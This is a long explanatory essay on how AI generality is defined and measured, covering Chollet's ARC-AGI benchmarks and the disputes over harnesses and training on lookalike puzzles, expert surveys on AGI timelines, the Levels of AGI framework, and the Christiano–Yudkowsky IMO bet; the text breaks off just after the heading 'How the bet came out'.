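Chollet objects that enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce any level of skill on an ordinary benchmark, and this objection applies even to intelligence tests made for people. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like the ones in those tests. Chollet writes that developers of such programs solve the puzzles themselves, in abstract form, and then code the solution. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

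His formal definition measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. For a single task, and for systems that reach the same level of skill, the core of it is

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

All three quantities are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share the system has at the start, and experience is the share it picks up from examples or practice. Generalization difficulty is the share that neither supplies and the system has to work out. In the full definition, higher skill also raises the score, which is averaged over many tasks.

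Suppose two programs learn a new board game and play it equally well. The first program's builders built in 70% of what it needed and practice games supplied another 20%, so it worked out the remaining 10% and scores 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, on Chollet's measure. The second started with 10%, learned 15% from a few games and worked out the remaining 75%, so it scores 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. By this measure, the second is 27 times as intelligent with respect to this game, although it plays no better.

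Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. In practice, the definition serves as a guide to designing tests, which should limit what a system needs to know beforehand, give it very few examples, and make every task new.

The tasks must also be new to the people who built the system. Chollet's developer-aware generalization in effect treats the developer as part of the system, so anything the developer knew about the task counts as already seen. By this standard, the chess features that Deep Blue's team added after studying the 1996 match were not new to the machine in 1997, even though the machine learned nothing from those games.

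### Coloured grids and o3

The first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. People take about 30 seconds on each. The test puzzles are private, and each has its own rule.

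Even so, the first systems to make progress were highly specialised. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. That year Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the benchmarks and yearly contests on them. The best 2024 contest entry reached 53.5% by training its model further on the examples in each puzzle.

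In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 overtook all of these. A preview version scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet's announcement, reprinted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). Willison noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles. That is about $17 a puzzle, and would put the expensive setting at nearly $2,900 a puzzle. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* later estimated $200 a puzzle for the cheaper setting, based on OpenAI's price for a similar model. That would put the expensive setting at about $34,000 a puzzle. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the high score had taken 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally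 estimated*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and rejected the idea that its score came only from brute force. But Chollet's announcement also mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on about three-quarters of the benchmark's public training set, which started an argument. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

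Training on those puzzles broke no rule. ARC Prize publishes them for training, contest entrants also use them, and the private test puzzles are different. But a person who solves an ARC puzzle in 30 seconds has not studied hundreds of others first. The result was therefore good evidence that o3 could work out new rules within a familiar format, and weaker evidence of what it would do with an unfamiliar one. GPT-4o scored 5% even though ARC material had been on the public web for years, so exposure alone does not explain the jump.

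ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take people about 300 seconds to work out. The cheaper version of o3 scored an estimated 4%, and GPT-4.5 scored 0%. These scores do not settle the argument about o3's training, because the puzzles were also much harder.

### Practising on lookalikes

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the next contest reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The winners, from NVIDIA, trained a small model on artificial puzzles. By July 2026, general models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 90%.

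ARC Prize suspects that part of this rise came from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report on its third benchmark, describes how this could happen. A developer has a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most of the private test puzzles would resemble something in the training data.

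The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on information about the benchmark, which could have come from ordinary web pages as easily as from deliberate practice. ARC Prize leaves open whether the training was incidental or intentional.

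The contests show more directly that people can engineer a system to do well at ARC. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. GPT-4.5, a far larger general-purpose model, had scored 0%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, form a theory of the game, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

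An in-house studio wrote the games and tried to keep them unlike existing ones. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, since a picture of a key, for example, would suggest a lock. The studio also compared new games with one another and judged two too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are private and used for contests.

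The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. For each level, the baseline $h$ is roughly the median among the first-time players who finished it, out of ten. A system that takes $a$ actions gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels weigh more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of 15. Suppose a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. The three finished levels earn 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the game score is $(1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or 15%. Reasoning is free, but every action counts, which links the score to Chollet's idea of learning efficiently from little experience.

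ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI later estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%. Among leading AI models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest at launch, with 0.50%.

### What counts as preparation

The technical report distinguishes two ways of preparing too closely for the benchmark. Task-specific overfitting means building a system with knowledge of particular public games and testing it on them. To show that such scores mean little, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training on thousands of imitations of them or by writing suitable strategies into a harness.

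The official leaderboard was meant to exclude both. ARC Prize would test only general models that anyone could use through a developer's ordinary interface, with the same short prompt and no added tools. Systems with special harnesses could go on a separate community leaderboard, where their makers report their own scores. The policy applies developer-aware generalization fairly literally, in that the builders, like a person arriving at the testing centre, should not have seen this kind of task before.

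ARC Prize used an experiment to defend the ban on harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness. On another game it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses help with games their builders know but not with unfamiliar ones.

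The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and give its moves in the required format. The comparison is weaker evidence about familiarity, because ARC Prize does not list either game among the harness's three targets. By that account, the Duke harness worked very well on one game its builders had not prepared for and failed on another.

A general-purpose harness also beat the official results early on. In May, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* listed OpenClaw, an ordinary agent harness with memory and code execution, at 5.2% on the public games. ARC Prize was changing its own test conditions too. When Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* linked to a reworded standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward from turn to turn.

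### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score was a record, but strangely low for a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it scandalous and treated it as a fact about the model. Two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI responded on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers read the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded all of the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation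 could hold at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI's researchers then ran the public games with two settings from its products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the same games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The often-quoted rise from 7.8% to 38.3% compares scores from two different sets of games.

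The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's first reply, that using one method for every provider keeps the comparison fair. Chollet then said he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer could use. He said that different settings for different companies might create a parity problem, but that this was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

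This conceded OpenAI's main point while keeping the ban on preparation. Keeping a model's reasoning is not a strategy for ARC games, and OpenAI had built the setting for other purposes. The website Noqta observed that gains from keeping a model's memory presumably carry over to other tasks, whereas gains from fitting a harness to particular games may not.

### Two harnesses on the leaderboard

ARC Prize adopted the distinction in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Official Testing Policy* now allows two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, such as compaction and keeping private reasoning. ARC Prize reports the two sets of results separately.

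Faisal gives the latest scores under both conditions for several models. The table's adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, 97.72%, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the harness. It must be the adapter, since the model's standard score is much lower.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
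| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores from different columns are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that a widely shared comparison had set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models, still a very large gain for two months.

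The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there was little private reasoning to keep, which suggests that much of the gain came from a better record of the game itself. ARC Prize found that Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

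### Can a harness be neutral?

The table also shows that giving every model the same interface does not make the comparison neutral. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The Standard harness favours models that write useful notes in their visible replies over models trained to plan in private and look back at those plans, though either habit can serve a user well. Removing all special support therefore still gives some designs an advantage, and OpenAI was right to object that such a test measures the harness along with the model.

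Comparing models with people doesn't identify a neutral condition either. Human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, which supports using the adapter. But they had no notepad and could not run code, so giving models those tools would give them something the people didn't have.

The ban also affects the same engineering differently depending on who does it. ARC Prize adds no tools to the models it tests, but it acknowledges that a model may use tools behind its developer's interface, where outsiders cannot see them. It expects the best ideas from independent harnesses to move behind that interface, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to part of o1. An outside programmer's memory system would put a model on the community leaderboard, while a similar one inside a company's product could count as part of the model. The verified leaderboard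 also normally requires a commercial provider to earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize argues that companies with many customers face pressure to make models that work generally, but the rule favours large developers.

Developers of harnesses argue that the official scores leave out much of what current models can do. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% with a harness the company offers for general use. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The harness reached 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and where it scored below 80%, Fable 5 also played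 and the team kept the better score.

Both results are useful to someone deciding how to deploy a model. The 99% is a poor estimate of how the model would do on a new kind of task without a harness, because the team chose the method with these games in mind and could study the public ones. The method is general, since writing down a theory and testing it is a sensible way to approach many problems. The harness is still preparation for ARC-AGI-3 in Chollet's sense, because its builders knew what sort of test was coming.

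The contests reward that sort of preparation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard using an open-weight model on one graphics card, with nine hours and no internet access. It tested ideas about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, with no single one decisive. Contest entries and commercial models play different hidden games, so this score is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness. But it suggests that good engineering can make up for a considerable difference between models.

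Chollet's rule does not need a neutral harness. The rule depends on whether people built something for this benchmark, which anyone can check for a documented setting that already runs in ordinary products. ARC Prize can then publish two valid scores and let readers choose the one that suits their question. The rule is much harder to enforce on training, because a company could train a model on thousands of imitation games and the finished model would look like any other general product from outside. ARC Prize's main checks are to keep the test games unlike the public ones and to monitor the gap between public and semi-private scores.

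Those checks are imperfect. The April technical report described the public games as easier than the private ones, but the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set, so it is unclear what gap to expect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitation games, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

ARC Prize's longer-term defence is to keep replacing the test roughly once a year. ARC Prize did not call Astra's result artificial general intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will set tasks that require new ideas.

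## Definitions and expert surveys: how generality is written down

Whether Astra's result counts as artificial general intelligence depends on which of many definitions is used. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions in a table. They range from Gary Marcus's, an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as reliable as a person, to an AI that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people.

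One way to compare definitions of advanced AI is to ask whether they would include an imaginary warehouse of specialised machines. One machine plays chess, another reads X-rays, and so on through most kinds of work, but none can do another's job or learn a new one. The answer often depends on a word or two in the definition.

### A survey about machines in the plural

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* explains that the questions have stayed almost identical so that the answers can show changes of opinion. The 2024 results appeared as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought".

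Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Its main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They wanted the definition to capture the common idea of "general AI", as opposed to narrow AI. But because it refers to "machines" in the plural, a large enough collection of task-specific machines would also satisfy it.

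The researchers adapted the definition from an older survey, which, by their account, described a single machine able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Their version is more demanding, as they said, because the machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is also looser, because any number of machines can share the work.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) prints the definition used in a 2019 survey, under which machines must be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that matter economically. "Almost all" meant more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations.

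The two definitions still differ on the warehouse. O*NET is a finite list, so a team could work through it one machine at a time and stop at 90%. "Every task" is open-ended and includes building a machine for a job nobody has thought of yet. A warehouse that could do that would be general in the most demanding sense, since it could learn unfamiliar tasks without its builders. The AI Impacts definition therefore requires generality, but only by implication, and few respondents seem likely to have worked this out during a 12-minute survey.

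### Milestones with conditions attached

The surveys also ask when machines will be able to do particular tasks. The 2023 edition counts a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A system built only for that task could meet this definition, so question writers who want evidence of broader ability have to add conditions.

Several milestones in the 2016 survey include restrictions. One requires a program to beat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Without that restriction, the milestone would have been out of date, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened. According to the description, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's lifetime. Respondents expected the restricted Go milestone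 to take 17.6 years. They expected a machine to win the World Series of Poker, which had no such restriction, in 3.6 years.

AlphaGo Zero needed only 4.9 million games to surpass the program that beat Lee Sedol, but that is still about a hundred times as many as Lee had played. Critics of Deep Blue were often accused of inventing their objections after the match, whereas this milestone included the objection, with a specific number, before the next result came in.

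Other conditions restrict different kinds of help. One milestone requires a program to beat professional testers at all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. MuZero missed it in 2019 because it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another requires a robot to assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware. A third requires a system to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, though it may train on other games first. ARC-AGI-3 later tested something similar.

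A milestone's conditions can also make it unclear whether anyone has reached it. Respondents in 2016 thought it would take about 43 years for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. Ten years later, OpenAI's internal version of Astra solved ten open problems. A strict judge could still say the milestone has not been reached, because mathematicians had already posed those problems.

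### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents instead got a question about full automation of labor, the point when it becomes possible to build machines that do every occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares answers from the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part, with earlier ones. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

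| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so for any year $t$

$$P(\text{every occupation by } t) \ge P(\text{every task by } t).$$

In 2023, the researchers surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but put the 50% point for full automation of labor at 2116. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this gap.

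Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differed. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about actual jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have pictured physical work for one question but not the other, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility.

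Perhaps a job also suggests one worker who copes with whatever comes up, while "every task" suggests a list. The gap would then be partly a disagreement about generality. The wording doesn't support this guess, since a definition that asks only whether machines "could be built" for each occupation should, if anything, produce earlier dates.

Whatever its cause, the size of the gap is a reason for caution about the dates. The HLMI forecast moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but by 69 years when the question changed. Even with the same definition, respondents who named a year for a given probability reached 50% in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for given years reached it in 34. Turning the answers into a single curve takes further judgement calls, according to Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse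 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Yet the later date rarely makes the headline. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledges that its headline figure was biased because it left out the question about occupations.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a public survey published by Anthropic, found a similar split. In it, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both expectations could be right, because a system that makes such a discovery might be good at little else.

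Definitions also change as people repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap but defines HLMI with the older survey's wording, which refers to most human professions. Two accounts of a more recent forecasting exercise also differ. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes the AI Impacts wording and takes it to include robotics, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same milestone as outperforming humans at every cognitive task. Both give 2030 as the middle forecast, but a machine could meet the second description without being able to do physical tasks such as fixing a leaking pipe.

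The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem in 2025. It asked its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually judge AI progress "rapid", then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a reader objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of the general public and of forecasters with strong records in geopolitics.

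### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), grades skill and breadth separately on a grid instead of setting a single threshold. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and it has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

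| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or a little better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| 3 Expert | top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4 Exceptional | top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

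Deep Blue's place is about right for a machine that beat the world champion by one point over six games. AlphaZero is a level higher because no person could compete with it. It shares a cell with Stockfish, although DeepMind applied one method to three games and Stockfish's developers have spent years tuning a program for chess alone. The grid deliberately leaves out that difference because Morris and colleagues want definitions to focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. The generality of AlphaZero's method, which was most of what made it interesting, therefore doesn't affect its placement.

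GPT-6 Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but its level is harder to place. The level depends on the minimum standard it meets across most cognitive tasks, so its ordinary results matter more than its best ones. A version of it has solved mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve for a decade. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests the learning of new skills, it was usually more efficient than the median player when it ran with the adapter. It would still lose to Deep Blue at chess unless it wrote or downloaded an engine. Competent seems a reasonable minimum level for the whole system, with much higher ratings in some areas.

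Nobody can confirm that placement, because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that the company that wrote the framework also builds the systems the framework would grade. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that breadth should have several grades instead of two. Google returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

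The warehouse would fail as AGI on this scheme because it cannot learn. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. Being made of separate machines would not disqualify the warehouse, because the scheme does not judge methods, and a program that passed each request to the right specialist would make it look like one system. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus addresses the warehouse more directly by requiring a "unified" system.

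### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total, using tasks like those psychologists use to test people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
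|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Adding up the scores gives credit for a collection of separate specialised programs. If a team attached programs to GPT-5 that earned full marks for vision, hearing and speed, the total would rise from 57% to 74%, but the model would reason and remember no better than before. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that totals can mislead, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They write that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. Some tests, such as following a film, also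 need several abilities at once, and unconnected specialised programs would fail them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also object to "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another, such as feeding a model a huge amount of text on every request because it cannot store new memories. Most of the memory aids in the Pokémon and ARC-AGI harnesses would probably qualify. Morris and colleagues would ignore such workarounds if the system did the task, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think they create an illusion of generality and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. The Pokémon results fit both views. Early models depended on their harnesses, but a later one needed very little help, so a workaround can also be an early sign of what future models will do alone.

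### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It states no condition about learning, breadth within one system, or how the systems do the work. On the most natural reading, a warehouse of separate machines qualifies if the machines run themselves and together outperform humans at most paid work. The text also allows a stricter reading, in which each system must do most of the work by itself.

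OpenAI has also used other wording, as in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Here "generally" could mean in all areas or usually. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission and promises "truly general AI", without defining that phrase or AGI.

Morris and colleagues approve of the charter definition's focus on results but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They add that measuring economic value seems to require deploying the system, which law or custom may prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

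### Outcomes or generality

The case for defining milestones by outcome is that the effects do not depend on the method. A radiographer who loses a job to AI is unemployed whether the work went to forty narrow programs or a single model. A government planning for unemployment should therefore care about the share of work that machines can do, and the 2019 survey's word "collectively" suits that purpose. Outsiders can also check outcomes more easily than methods, because companies disclose little about how they train their models.

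Generality matters more to someone who wants to predict what will happen next. Building a machine for one task is little help in predicting how long the next machine will take, because each needs its own engineers. When a general model improves, it tends to improve at many things together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well language models did on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models completed about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they completed over 70%. Models improved across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. The study covered only work that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it can't show whether the same will hold for plumbing or surgery.

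*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that a technology with broad uses must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary inventions before it changes society.

The two approaches come closer together when the outcome is open-ended. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. The definition doesn't mention generality, but research keeps producing tasks that nobody has listed, so a collection of machines built for fixed tasks would soon be inadequate. They now expect this point in 2027, whereas the 2016 survey put the automation of AI researchers' jobs 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. Part of the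 gap between the two forecasts comes from wording, since the survey asked about machines that are cheaper than people as well as better. The newer definition would be hard to use for settling a bet, because nobody outside a company can observe what it would rather do.

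## Bets and forecasting questions: how wording settled the outcome

People who bet on an AI milestone need rules that an outsider can check, whereas a company can judge privately whether it would rather rely on automated researchers. These rules, called resolution criteria, set who decides, on what evidence and by when. They also set how much task-specific engineering the winning system may contain, often without anyone noticing. Forecasters who asked nearly the same question about an AI gold medal at the IMO in 2025 got different answers. On Metaculus, the predicted date of a "weakly general" AI moved later while AI systems were improving.

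### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano thought, or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the probability that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold there below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

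They staked credibility instead of money. If an event happens, an observer who trusted two forecasters equally should shift trust in proportion to the probabilities they gave it. For gold and no gold, the ratios are

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} \approx 1.10.$$

An AI gold medal at the olympiad would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, which Christiano called one bit of epistemic credit. Four years without one would raise Christiano's relative weight by only a tenth. A reader objected that doubling was far too strong because neither man had studied the olympiad much. Christiano largely agreed and moved that part of the post to a footnote.

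Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He fixed in advance which problem that was, normally Problem 6, so nobody could choose it after seeing the results. He made this forecast because he thought an AI could win gold by luck. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, specialised programs could probably handle most geometry, and an AI would have four chances to get an exam that suited it.

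A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest than the IMO, thought the gap between the two forecasts should be wider. The commenter argued that a dedicated program might score 35 points on the 2015 IMO by solving two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation, yet have no way to approach Problem 6. In the commenter's view, the two forecasts could be close only if the bet were limited to general problem-solving systems.

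The bet did not require a general-purpose system. A collection of solvers, each written for one type of olympiad problem, could have won it for Yudkowsky just as a language model could. Christiano's 8% estimate was mostly about the specialised route. He later explained on the forecasting site Manifold that his main worry had been a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low gold cutoff.

### What would count as a win

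Yudkowsky's 16% forecast originally referred to the IMO Grand Challenge. He then noticed its rule that the AI must be open source before the first day of the contest, and called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real capability. He restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's summary dropped the open-source rule but kept the requirement that the AI be built before the contest.

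The difference matters because solutions appear online within days of the exam, so a model finished in December 2025 would probably have been trained on them. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had the same ambiguity. It would resolve Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader complained that this favoured Yes because one generous judge would be enough. Others asked Yudkowsky how he would rule in unclear cases, and he replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how the debate had settled and write it up. Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version but closed it because the criteria were "not really good enough", so its "N/A" result on 9 December doesn't show how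 the bet turned out.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published the terms on which he would concede. The proofs could be formal or in ordinary prose, and the company could grade them itself if the grading looked defensible. Only full solutions counted. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and its builders had to choose the software and settings before seeing the problems. The system could generate many proofs and pick one automatically, but a company could not run a hundred systems and report whichever won. People could translate a problem into a formal language if the translation would not help a human contestant.

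These terms mostly concern timing and honest reporting. None of them limits training on olympiad problems or requires the system to do anything else.

### How the bet came out

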